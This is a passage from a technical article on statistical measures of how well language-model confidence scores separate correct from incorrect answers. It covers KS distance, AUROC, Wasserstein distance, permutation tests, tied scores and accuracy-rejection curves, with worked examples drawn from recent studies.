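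*Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency* (Gleiss, 2025) gives the same formula for medical risk models under the name "standardized total gain", and cites an earlier proof that it equals Youden's index at the base rate. The paper's data cover 578 Covid-19 patients, of whom 14.7% died in hospital after the fourth day. The risks predicted from age differed from 0.147 by an average of 0.133, so the formula gives 0.133/0.251, or 0.53. Counting patients also gives 0.53, because the predicted risk was above average for 81% of the patients who died and 28% of the others.

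The original scores in the example are uncalibrated, but they have the same KS distance as the corrected scores because the correction kept the four groups in the same order. The formula therefore also works for uncalibrated scores, using each group's accuracy in place of its score, as long as accuracy rises with confidence.

Without that condition, the formula can overestimate the KS distance. Suppose the 300 answers with an accuracy of 0.95 had a score of 0.60 instead of 0.85. The accuracies would still differ from the base rate by 0.15 on average, so the formula would still give 0.357. But $F_0 - F_1$ would be 0.119, −0.238, −0.095 and 0 at the four scores, from lowest to highest, so the KS distance would be 0.238. The formula gives the KS distance that recalibration could achieve by ordering the groups by accuracy.

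Tasche shows that the same condition determines whether a threshold is the best rule. If default risk falls steadily as the credit score rises, no other rule based on the score can catch more defaulters than a threshold for the same number of false alarms. A rule that selects separate ranges of scores can do better if the risk goes up and down.

The formula also shows how the KS distance differs from resolution. Resolution averages the squared distances between group accuracy and the base rate, while the KS distance averages the absolute distances and rescales them. As a result, merging groups on the same side of the base rate does not change the KS distance. If the model gave one score to all 700 answers that now have 0.50, 0.70 or 0.80, the KS distance would stay at 0.357, but resolution would fall from 0.0305 to 0.0268. A reviewer could no longer use the scores to find the worst of those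 answers. In the Covid-19 data, Gleiss replaced age with two groups split at 71 years, the age at which predicted risk is average. The standardized total gain barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54, but the share of variation explained, which is resolution divided by uncertainty, fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

### AUROC uses every threshold

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, takes all thresholds into account. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that this area equals the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one, with ties counted as half.

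The example contains 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 124,975 of them, and the two scores are equal in 53,050. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it equals (124,975 + 26,525)/210,000 = 0.721. Ties make up a quarter of all pairs, so a program that counted them as zero would report 0.595.

Adeodato and Melo (2016), in *On the equivalence between Kolmogorov-Smirnov and ROC curve metrics for binary classification*, prove that AUROC equals 0.5 plus the area under the KS curve. For the example, this curve plots the gap $F_0 - F_1$ against the share of answers counted, from the lowest score to the highest. The gap is 0.119 after 10% of the answers, 0.262 after 30%, 0.357 after 70% and 0 at the end. Connecting these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.221 under the curve, so the AUROC is 0.721.

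The KS distance is thus the peak of the curve, and AUROC minus 0.5 is its average height. Adeodato and Melo call the peak a "poor single point metric" and say that only finance uses it. That is too harsh if the user really does need just one threshold and can choose it freely, but for comparing scores in general they have a point. When accuracy rises with confidence,

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}D \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} + D - \tfrac{1}{2}D^2$$

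A KS distance of 0.357 is compatible with any AUROC from 0.679 to 0.793. AUROC is lowest when the score has only two values, and highest when the gap between the two cumulative distributions stays at its peak over the widest possible range of thresholds. In practice, the two measures are often correlated. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, reports a correlation of 0.88 between Youden's index and AUROC on its datasets.

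Published AUROCs for language models vary widely. In a conversational question-answering test, *Not One Belief* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.564 for stated confidence, hardly better than chance, and about 0.85 for both the likelihood of the answer and P(True). After a second turn in which the user tried to persuade the model, the AUROC rose to 0.729 for stated confidence and fell to 0.630 for likelihood. The example's 0.721 is therefore plausible for a real model, though not especially good.

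Grading errors also affect AUROC. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four open models on TriviaQA, using the average log probability of each answer's tokens as the score. The original grading program often rejected correct answers that appeared inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the labels, Mistral's AUROC dropped from 0.855 to 0.792, moving it from first place to third. The corrected values for the four models range from 0.760 to 0.847.

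A high AUROC may reflect differences between questions more than differences between answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten have a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten have a score of 0. AUROC over the 20 answers is 0.9, and the KS distance is 0.8. Within each question, however, AUROC is 0.5 and the KS distance is 0, so the score can't help choose among that question's answers.

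The same problem arises when a model's knowledge changes. Wang and colleagues studied successive versions of models during training and selected the questions that one version answered correctly and another incorrectly. On these questions, difficulty alone can't explain which answer is right. One of their scores was the total probability of an answer's different wordings, estimated from ten likely responses found by search rather than sampling. For the 8-billion-parameter model Marin, the AUROC of this score was 0.886 on all Jeopardy questions but 0.760 on the selected ones.

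### Wasserstein distance uses the size of the scores

KS distance and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, also depends on how far apart they are. It is the smallest average change that would turn one group's distribution of scores into the other's, and it equals the area between the cumulative distributions:

$$W = \int_0^1 \lvert F_0(t) - F_1(t) \rvert\,dt$$

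In the example, the gap between $F_0$ and $F_1$ is 0.119 for scores from 0.50 to 0.70, 0.262 from 0.70 to 0.80 and 0.357 from 0.80 to 0.85. Multiplying each gap by the width of its interval and adding the results gives $0.0238 + 0.0262 + 0.0179 = 0.068$. Because $F_0$ is never below $F_1$ here, this sum is also the difference between the mean score of correct answers (0.785) and that of incorrect ones (0.718).

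*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both KS and Wasserstein distances to check whether numbers that a language model generates follow the distribution requested in the prompt. The scale of those numbers has a fixed meaning, which is true of confidence scores only if they are calibrated.

| Scores | KS distance | AUROC | Wasserstein distance |
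|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.357 | 0.721 | 0.068 |
| The model's own, halved | 0.357 | 0.721 | 0.034 |
| Corrected to group accuracy | 0.357 | 0.721 | 0.145 |
| Constant 0.70 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| The model's own, subtracted from 1.35 | 0.357 | 0.279 | 0.068 |

Rescaling the scores without changing their order or creating ties leaves the KS distance and AUROC unchanged. But halving the scores halves the Wasserstein distance, and a developer could raise it by spreading the scores out. Rounding can change all three measures because it may create ties. If the model rounded 0.85 down to 0.80, the KS distance would fall to 0.262 and AUROC to 0.636.

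For calibrated scores, the Wasserstein distance equals resolution divided by uncertainty (0.0305/0.21 = 0.145 in the example), so it measures the same thing as resolution. For uncalibrated scores, it depends both on how well the scores separate correct from incorrect answers and on how the model uses the scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC to avoid this problem, because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and the number of samples limits how many values sampled confidence can take.

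### A large distance in the wrong direction

The KS distance has a serious weakness in that it doesn't show whether correct or incorrect answers get the higher scores. Subtracting every score from 1.35, as in the last row of the table, swaps 0.50 and 0.85, so the model is now most confident in its least accurate answers. The KS distance is still 0.357 because the formula uses the absolute value of the gap. AUROC falls to 0.279, well below the 0.5 of random guessing.

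*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compares confidence distributions for correct and incorrect answers. The two distributions were well separated for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, and nearly overlapped for LLaMA-3.1-8B on the science questions of GPQA. For Qwen2.5-Math on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, incorrect answers had higher mean confidence than correct ones. An evaluator who saw only an unsigned KS distance could mistake this reversal for useful confidence.

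Reporting the largest value of $F_0 - F_1$, without taking the absolute value, fixes this. That value is 0.357 for the model's own scores and 0 for the reversed ones.

Even a signed distance doesn't show that confidence ranks the answers well. Suppose every correct answer has a score of 0.80, while half of the incorrect answers have 0.50 and half have 0.95. Half of the incorrect answers and none of the correct ones score 0.50 or lower, so the KS distance is 0.5. But AUROC is 0.5, the chance level, because a correct answer scores higher than half of the incorrect ones and lower than the other half.

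The KS distance reflects a real benefit here that AUROC misses. A threshold between 0.50 and 0.80 would reject half of the incorrect answers and keep every correct one. But a user who accepted only scores above 0.80 to be more careful would be left with nothing but incorrect answers.

Recalibration would replace 0.50 and 0.95 with 0, and 0.80 with 1, raising both the KS distance and AUROC to 1. Hand and Krzanowski equate the KS distance with one minus the overlap between the two distributions, but the two are equal only if accuracy also rises or falls steadily with the score. In this example, the distributions of the original scores don't overlap, so one minus the overlap is 1, but the KS distance is 0.5.

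### The KS threshold and the user's costs

The threshold that produces the KS distance is not necessarily a good cut-off for accepting answers. When accuracy rises with confidence, this threshold accepts the groups whose accuracy is above the base rate and rejects those below it. In the example, it rejects the 400 answers with a score of 0.80, because their accuracy of 0.65 is below the base rate of 0.70.

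That rule doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, which compares cut-offs for mental-health questionnaires, notes that maximizing Youden's index assumes sensitivity and specificity are equally important. With 700 correct and 300 incorrect answers, rejecting seven correct ones therefore counts the same as accepting three incorrect ones. The KS threshold rejects 415 correct answers and accepts 15 incorrect ones, which makes 430 mistakes. Accepting every answer would result in 300 mistakes, and rejecting only those with a score of 0.50 would result in 290, the minimum.

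In the earlier example of checking costs, a wrong answer costs \$10 and a check costs \$2.50, so it pays to check any group with an accuracy below 0.75. The KS threshold happens to give the same policy, because no group has an accuracy between 0.70 and 0.75. If a check cost \$4, it would pay to check only groups with an accuracy below 0.60. Using the KS threshold would cost \$2,950, compared with \$2,750 for checking only the answers with scores of 0.50 and 0.70. The two rules have the same cut-off only when the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error equals the model's error rate, which here would require a \$3 check at an error rate of 30%.

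Many users start with a limit on errors instead of a cost. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun et al., 2026) notes that operators usually fix the highest error rate they will tolerate. If that limit is 25% of accepted answers, the user in the example can accept the 700 answers with a score of 0.80 or 0.85, of which 22% are wrong. The KS threshold would accept only 300. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, similarly objects that Youden's index gives one fixed threshold and does not aim for a chosen rate of false alarms.

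Two scores with nearly equal KS distances and AUROCs can perform very differently at the threshold a user needs. For the four models in Cacioli's study, the estimated spread of scores among incorrect answers ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 times the spread among correct ones. Two hypothetical models at these extremes, both with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.80, would have KS distances of 0.46 and 0.45. But a user who could accept at most 5% of the incorrect answers would keep 41% of the correct answers with the model whose ratio is 0.78, and only 26% with the other. An evaluator who knows the user's limit should report the share of correct answers accepted at that limit along with any overall measure of separation.

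## What a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can and cannot establish

The KS distance of 0.357 in the example comes from a single sample of 1,000 answers. Another 1,000 questions would give a different value, and even a score unrelated to correctness would show some gap between correct and incorrect answers. Evaluators use the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. The test is easy to pass on a large benchmark, where even a nearly useless score will show a statistically significant gap.

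### The null hypothesis and the critical value

The null hypothesis is that correct and incorrect answers have identical score distributions:

$$H_0:\; F_0(t) = F_1(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Here $F_0$ and $F_1$ describe all the answers the model might have given to questions of this kind, and the sample only estimates them. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a distance at least as large as the observed one. By convention, an evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

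Let $n_1$ be the number of correct answers and $n_0$ the number of incorrect ones. For large samples, the evaluator can reject the null hypothesis at level $\alpha$ if

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n_0+n_1}{n_0\,n_1}}$$

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (Hong, Caldas and Liu, 2025) used this rule to compare GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to opinion surveys with people's answers, but the rule applies to any two independent samples. At the 5% level, the first square root is 1.358. With 700 correct and 300 incorrect answers, the second is 0.069, so the critical value is 0.094. The example's Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.357 is almost four times that, and its p-value is about $10^{-23}$.

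Rejecting the null hypothesis means only that the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers differ somewhere. Neither a two-sided test nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance shows which group has the higher scores or whether the scores are calibrated.

A one-sided test restores the direction of the difference. In SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, the evaluator passes the scores of the incorrect answers to the test function first and sets the alternative to "greater". The function then uses the largest positive value of $F_0 - F_1$, the signed distance recommended earlier. It also returns the KS threshold, the score at which this gap is largest.

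Even the one-sided test requires $F_0$ to be above $F_1$ at just one score or more. In the earlier case, where half of the incorrect answers score 0.50, half score 0.95 and every correct answer scores 0.80, the one-sided tests in both directions would be significant with a large enough sample.

### How the bar moves with the number of answers

The critical value also equals $1.358/\sqrt{N\pi(1-\pi)}$, where $N$ is the total number of answers and $\pi$ is the base rate. The table gives this value for four samples, along with the average distance that a continuous score unrelated to correctness would produce, which is about $0.87/\sqrt{N\pi(1-\pi)}$.

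| Correct | Incorrect | Average distance by chance | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0.19 | 0.296 |
| 700 | 300 | 0.06 | 0.094 |
| 950 | 50 | 0.13 | 0.197 |
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.030 |

With ten times as many answers, the critical value falls by a factor of about three, so a large enough benchmark will make almost any difference significant. At a base rate of 0.70, a distance of 0.02 becomes significant with about 22,000 answers. A threshold with that distance might accept 50% of the incorrect answers and 52% of the correct ones. That would raise accuracy among the accepted answers from 70% to 70.8%, a gain too small to be useful to most users.

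P-values are also a poor way to compare scores. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* points out that, as samples grow, small deviations can lead to rejection, and that rejection does not show which method is closer to its target. That paper compares generated numbers with a requested distribution, but confidence scores have the same problem. Two scores with distances of 0.15 and 0.40 on 10,000 answers would both have p-values very close to zero. The smallest value SciPy's exact two-sided calculation can return is about $10^{-16}$, so a p-value of that size may reflect the limits of the arithmetic.

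When errors are rare, the test can miss real differences in confidence between correct and incorrect answers. With 50 errors among 1,000 answers, the critical value is 0.197, more than twice what it is with 300 errors. Adding correct answers barely helps, because the critical value stays above 0.192 however many are added. A model that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 4,400 questions to give the test the same sensitivity as 1,000 questions at 70% accuracy. A benchmark of fixed size therefore provides less evidence about whether confidence separates correct from incorrect answers as models become more accurate.

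Failing to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence that a confidence score is useless. With 70 correct and 30 incorrect answers, the test would usually fail to detect a true distance of 0.20 between the two score distributions.

### The distance of a useless score

The third column of the table is a noise floor, the average KS distance that chance alone produces. It is above zero because the KS distance, like ECE, can't be negative, so chance gaps don't cancel out. A score unrelated to correctness has an average distance of about 0.06 with groups of 700 and 300 answers, and about 0.19 with groups of 70 and 30. A paper that reported a distance of 0.19 on 100 questions, without the two sample sizes or a p-value, would give readers no reason to think the score worked.

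An example in SciPy's documentation draws 105 and 95 numbers from the same normal distribution and gets a distance of 0.109, with a p-value of 0.54. The formula predicts an average distance of 0.12 for samples of this size. The example then shifts one distribution up by half a standard deviation, draws again, and gets a distance of 0.41. The true distance between the two distributions is only 0.20, so this unusual draw gave a value twice the real one. Its p-value of $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$ correctly indicates that the distributions differ, but does not show that the distance is exaggerated.

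The noise floor matters most when the true distance is close to zero, because the largest gap may then occur anywhere on the scale. When one gap is clearly larger than the others, as at 0.80 in the example, chance raises it about as often as it lowers it. Evaluators therefore can't correct for noise by subtracting a constant.

### Tied scores make the standard test too cautious

The usual p-value assumes continuous scores, which almost never repeat. Stated confidence scores violate this assumption because models reuse a few round numbers. With few distinct scores, there are few places where a large gap between the two distributions could arise by chance. Scores unrelated to correctness therefore produce smaller gaps than the standard formula assumes, which makes the p-value too high.

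In the example, the two cumulative distributions can differ at only three scores, because both reach 1 at 0.85. If correctness were unrelated to those scores, the average distance would be about 0.036 instead of 0.060, and the 5% critical value would be about 0.07 instead of 0.094. The standard test would give a false positive about 0.6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A significant result is therefore more trustworthy, but the test is also more likely to miss real separation.

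An "exact" p-value doesn't necessarily solve the problem of repeated values. SciPy attempts an exact calculation when both groups have fewer than 10,000 members, which avoids the large-sample approximation, but the test as documented still assumes continuous distributions. R Documentation's *KS2sample* describes a function that allows repeated values, in one-sided and two-sided versions. *Efficient exact calculation of p-values…* (Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev, 2026) presents a fast recurrence for such calculations.

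Ties may have made the KS test overly cautious in the survey study by Hong and colleagues. Each question had only a handful of options, which they converted to numbers, so their samples consisted almost entirely of ties. They ran one test with a chi-squared-type statistic and shuffled data, and a KS test with the standard critical value. On the questions where people's answers varied least, the first test found a difference between the model and about 35% of the demographic groups, while the KS test found one for about 20%. An overly cautious KS test would produce this pattern, but the gap could also arise because the two statistics are sensitive to different kinds of difference.

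### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test avoids the assumption of continuous scores. If correctness is unrelated to the score, any assignment of the 700 "correct" labels to the 1,000 answers was as likely as the real one. The evaluator can therefore generate the chance distribution from the data:

1. Compute the KS distance with the real labels.
2. Leave every score in place and shuffle the labels at random, keeping 700 correct and 300 incorrect.
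3. Recompute the distance.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, for example 9,999.
5. Count the shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

Hong and colleagues define the p-value as the share of shuffled distances that exceed the observed one. With tied scores, shuffled distances often equal the observed distance, so it is safer to count those too. Adding 1 to both the count and the number of shuffles includes the real labelling among the possibilities and prevents a p-value of zero. The average shuffled distance estimates the distance expected by chance for this set of scores, including its ties.

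Shuffling single labels still assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions ten times each and, in an extreme case, all ten answers to a question have the same score and label. The data then have 1,000 rows but only 100 independent observations. If 70 questions are answered correctly, a useless score has an average distance of 0.19, while the critical value for 700 correct and 300 incorrect answers is 0.094. The ordinary test would give a significant result for this useless score about 99% of the time.

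The remedy is to shuffle the labels in whole-question blocks. The ten labels of one question move together to the ten scores of another, so the shuffled data keep the clusters of the real data. If questions differ in their number of answers, the evaluator can swap labels only between questions with the same number.

Shuffling labels within each question instead tests whether the score distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. In the earlier example from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, the score separates an easy question from a hard one, and the KS distance over all 20 answers is 0.8. All answers to the same question have the same score, so shuffling within questions never changes the distance, and the p-value is 1.

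### An interval for the distance

An interval for the KS distance is more useful than a p-value for judging how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers. In the example, the 95% bootstrap interval is roughly 0.31 to 0.40. If the same question appears several times in the data, the evaluator should resample questions and keep all answers to each question together.

The interval lets users compare the distance with the minimum they need, which is more useful than comparing it with zero. A user who needs a distance of at least 0.25 can be fairly confident that this score meets the requirement, but one who needs at least 0.35 can't, even though the p-value is about $10^{-23}$.

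The bootstrap fails when the true KS distance is near zero, because it inflates the distance as it does ECE. For a continuous score that doesn't separate correct from incorrect answers, with groups of 700 and 300, the observed distance averages 0.06 and the resampled distances average about 0.085. No resampled distance is negative, so the bootstrap interval almost always excludes zero. The permutation test is the appropriate way to check whether there is any separation at all.

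### Five uncertainty scores on TriviaQA

Statistical significance was never in doubt in the *Semantic Volume* experiment. *Semantic Volume* used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers to TriviaQA questions, keeping 2,500 labelled correct and 2,500 labelled hallucinated. It plotted histograms of five uncertainty scores and ran a two-sample KS test on each. For a fixed total number of answers, equal groups give the lowest critical value, here 0.038 at the 5% level.

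Each AUROC reported for the same scores implies a minimum KS distance, and so a minimum amount by which the distance exceeds that value. This follows from the earlier upper limit on AUROC for a given KS distance, which holds whether or not accuracy rises steadily with the score.

| Uncertainty score | AUROC | Smallest possible KS distance |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token entropy | 0.639 | 0.15 |
| Log probabilities | 0.655 | 0.17 |
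| Lexical similarity | 0.733 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.739 | 0.28 |
| Semantic volume | 0.797 | 0.36 |

Even last-token entropy, the weakest of the five scores, has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance at least roughly four times the critical value of 0.038, so all five tests reject the null hypothesis. Only the size of the distance can distinguish a good score from a poor one. The best score, semantic volume, converts 20 sampled answers into vectors and measures how widely they spread.

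On a second set of 5,000 answers, to questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, last-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.566, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This still implies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of at least 0.068, which is statistically significant.

The test also cannot show whether the labels are correct. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, was below 0.3. A correct answer inside a long sentence can fall below that threshold and be mislabelled. If some of the scores also vary with answer length, part of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance may reflect length rather than correctness. A small p-value cannot rule this out, because it is evidence only that the scores are associated with the labels.

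### Token entropies in 80 experiments

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) applied the test to single tokens instead of whole answers. At each position in an answer, they calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, which is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. They paired ten models with eight question sets, generated about 500 answers for each of the 80 pairs, and had a language model judge which answers were hallucinated. For each pair, they compared the pooled token entropies from faithful answers with those from hallucinated answers.

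The difference was significant in 72 of the 80 pairs. If there had been no real differences, a 5% test would have produced about four significant results. But the median distance was only 0.100, and the middle half of the distances lay between 0.059 and 0.130. At the median distance, the best entropy threshold would flag a percentage of hallucinated tokens only ten points higher than the percentage of faithful tokens it flags, assuming hallucinated tokens have the higher entropy.

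Significance depends heavily on the number of tokens. With two pools of equal size, an observed distance of 0.100 is significant only if each pool has at least about 370 tokens, and a distance of 0.059 requires about 1,060. The researchers repeated the test on random subsamples of 50 to 10,000 tokens per pool, and 65% of the 3,200 tests were significant. That percentage mostly reflects the subsample sizes they chose. Using more small subsamples would have lowered it, even with the same models and answers.

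The distances were more informative than the p-values. The researchers' hallucination detector, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), tended to work better on pairs with larger distances (rank correlation 0.658). CES gives each answer one score, based on its mean and maximum token entropy. Its median AUROC was 0.653, which requires a KS distance of at least 0.17 between the scores of correct and incorrect answers, so whole answers can be easier to separate than their tokens.

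To test whether the two pools differed in more than their average, Villani and colleagues also subtracted each pool's mean from its entropies and repeated the KS test, which was now significant in all 80 pairs. They conclude that the shape of the distribution carries a substantial signal of its own. The result rules out a pure shift, in which every token's entropy rises by the same amount, but that was never very plausible because entropy can't fall below zero and models are nearly certain of many tokens.

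Subtracting the means can even create a gap between the distributions. Suppose 60% of the tokens in each pool have an entropy close to zero, and the pools' means are 0.20 and 0.25. After the subtraction, one cluster is at −0.20 and the other at −0.25, and between those values the cumulative distributions differ by about 0.6. This may be why the test detected more differences after the adjustment than before. The extra information added little to hallucination detection. Median AUROC was 0.652 for mean entropy alone and 0.653 for CES, although the improvement was highly significant in a paired test across the 80 experiments.

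The KS test was a poor detector. When the researchers used it to compare the tokens of a single answer with the pool of faithful ones, the median AUROC was 0.555 in their main comparison and 0.431, worse than chance, in a later robustness check. They attribute this to the small number of tokens in short answers. The KS distance also uses an absolute value, which probably contributes because an answer with unusually low entropy is as far from the reference as one with unusually high entropy.

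### Are tokens from one answer independent?

Pooling tokens brings back the problem of repeated observations. If some answers have high entropy throughout, 50 tokens from one of them provide much less information than 50 tokens from 50 answers. Villani and colleagues assume that the tokens of a faithful answer are independent draws from one distribution. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly true but argue that it is close enough.

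The researchers' main evidence is the correlation between the entropies of neighbouring tokens. Across 18,705 answers, the median correlation was 0.061, which reduces the effective number of tokens by about 11%. The correlation was within the range expected for independent tokens in 80.5% of the answers, but above 0.3 or below −0.3 in 15.8%. The researchers argue that the false-alarm rate is still correct, because the KS test works for any continuous distribution, and that dependence only makes the test slightly less sensitive.

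That last step is mistaken because the KS test, though it works for any continuous distribution, requires independent observations. Positive correlation makes large gaps more likely to arise by chance, which increases false alarms. At the median correlation the effect is small, and raising the critical value by about 6% would correct for it.

The correlation between neighbouring tokens is also the wrong quantity to check. Researchers normally calculate it around each answer's own mean, which removes the differences in level between answers that make pooled tokens dependent. Short answers can pass even with a moderate correlation, because the range accepted as consistent with independence is wide, extending to about 0.44 either side of zero for 20 tokens. The check also covers fewer than half of the roughly 40,000 answers that the 80 experiments should contain.

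The test also found no difference when the researchers compared faithful tokens with other faithful tokens, or hallucinated tokens with other hallucinated tokens. This would be convincing evidence if the two samples came from separate answers. But if they were drawn at random from one pool, both contained tokens from the same answers, and differences between answers would cancel out.

The critical value depends heavily on how strongly the tokens within an answer are related. A typical experiment has 365 faithful and 135 hallucinated answers. If they average 50 tokens each and all tokens are independent, the critical value is 0.019. If all the tokens in an answer are copies of one another, the effective sample size is only 500, the number of answers, and the critical value is 0.137. The median distance of 0.100 lies between the two. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two tokens of the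 same answer, the critical value would be about 0.036. Most of the 72 significant results would then probably remain significant, while the smallest distances would be in doubt. Shuffling the labels of whole answers, with each answer's tokens kept together, would show which results remain significant, without any assumption about how strongly the tokens are related.

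## Few values and prompt dependence in verbalised confidence

Language models use few of the 101 possible scores when a prompt asks for a confidence from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model gave only 15 to 28 different scores, and its three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

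Verbalised confidence scores cause problems for an evaluator because many answers have the same score, and the score may depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the answer.

### What a few high scores do to each measure

When a model uses only a few high confidence scores, most ECE bins are empty. Empty bins don't themselves distort ECE, and a few full bins are less noisy than many sparse ones, though Dai and Wang consider ECE unreliable in this situation. ECE loses information when different scores share a bin. If all the scores fall in one bin, ECE only ranks overconfident models with the same mean confidence by accuracy. Giving each distinct score its own bin avoids this.

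If a model gives only $k$ distinct scores, a user has only $k-1$ thresholds that accept some answers and reject others. The ROC curve therefore has at most $k-1$ corners between its end points, and the KS distance must occur at one of those thresholds.

A crowded top score also limits how good the measures can be. Let $q$ be the share of answers below the top score and $\pi$ the base rate. At best, all of those lower-scoring answers are wrong, and they then make up $q/(1-\pi)$ of the wrong answers. If $q$ is no larger than the error rate, it follows that

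$$F_0(t) - F_1(t) \le \frac{q}{1-\pi}, \qquad \text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q}{2(1-\pi)}$$

If a model is right 70% of the time and gives 95% of its answers the top score, its signed KS distance can't exceed 0.167 and its AUROC can't exceed 0.583, even after recalibration.

A model that uses only a few scores can still separate correct from incorrect answers well if enough answers score below the top. GPT-5.2's three most common scores covered 85% of its answers, but its AUROC was 0.88. Its most common score, 95, covered only 42%. By contrast, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test.

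### Joining the points of an accuracy–rejection curve

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different confidence scores, from 60% to 98%, and more than half were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its labels left 97.9% accuracy among the rest. A user who needed 98% would have to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

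An accuracy–rejection curve plots this trade-off as the accuracy of the answers a user keeps against the share rejected, starting with the lowest scores. The area under it, AUARC, is larger when the wrong answers are rejected first. With few distinct scores, the curve has only a few points, and the evaluator has to decide how to join them. An evaluator who draws straight lines assumes that accuracy rises steadily between two thresholds, while one who draws steps keeps it flat until the next threshold.

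Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the two rules for five confidence scores, averaging over four classification datasets.

| Confidence score from Qwen3-32B | Area with straight lines | Area with steps | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 1st to 5th |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 2nd to 4th |
| Stated confidence, best of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 3rd to 2nd |
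| Mean of four stated scores | 0.741 | 0.734 | 4th to 1st |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 5th to 3rd |

The model's answers and scores are the same in both columns, so the reversal comes entirely from the measurement. Much of it comes from the right-hand end of the curve. The accuracy of zero answers is undefined, and by convention the curve ends at 1. Drawing a straight line from the last real threshold to that point gives the score credit for accuracy that no user could obtain. This line gets longer as more answers share the top score.

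The example of 1,000 answers shows how large the effect can be. The third row of the table below shows the result when the user rejects tied answers in random order, averaged over the possible orders.

| Rule | The model's own scores | Constant 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| Steps | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Random order within ties | 0.843 | 0.700 |

With straight-line interpolation, a constant score does almost as well as the model's own scores, although it can't identify any wrong answers. In the Qwen3-32B comparison, random scores had an area of 0.652, which is close to the average accuracy, so a constant score would have reached about 0.83 with straight-line interpolation and beaten all five methods.

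Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps as the standard. Steps are much safer than straight lines, but they slightly understate performance, because a user can always reject some of the tied answers at random. The stepwise area can also rise without any new information. In the example, adding a tiny random number to each score would raise the area from 0.812 to 0.843 on average. Averaging over random orders avoids both faults. Kim and Kang do this for a related measure based on error rates.

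### Weighting the digits by their probability

A stated score of 95 hides the other numbers the model might have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover some of that information from the token probabilities of the two digits:

$$c = \frac{1}{100}\left(\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10\,d\,P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units} = d)\right)$$

Suppose the model writes 95. For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. For the second, it gave 5 a probability of 0.7 and 0 a probability of 0.3. The tens contribute 88 and the units 3.5, so the score is 91.5 out of 100, or 0.915. The formula is an approximation because the probabilities for the second digit assume that the first is 9.

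On SST-2, weighting increased the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630. A user who needed 98% accuracy now had to reject 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Across the four datasets, the stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE stayed almost the same (0.235 and 0.234). Breaking ties raises the stepwise AUARC even when done at random, so the smaller rise in AUROC is the better guide to how much information the weighting added.

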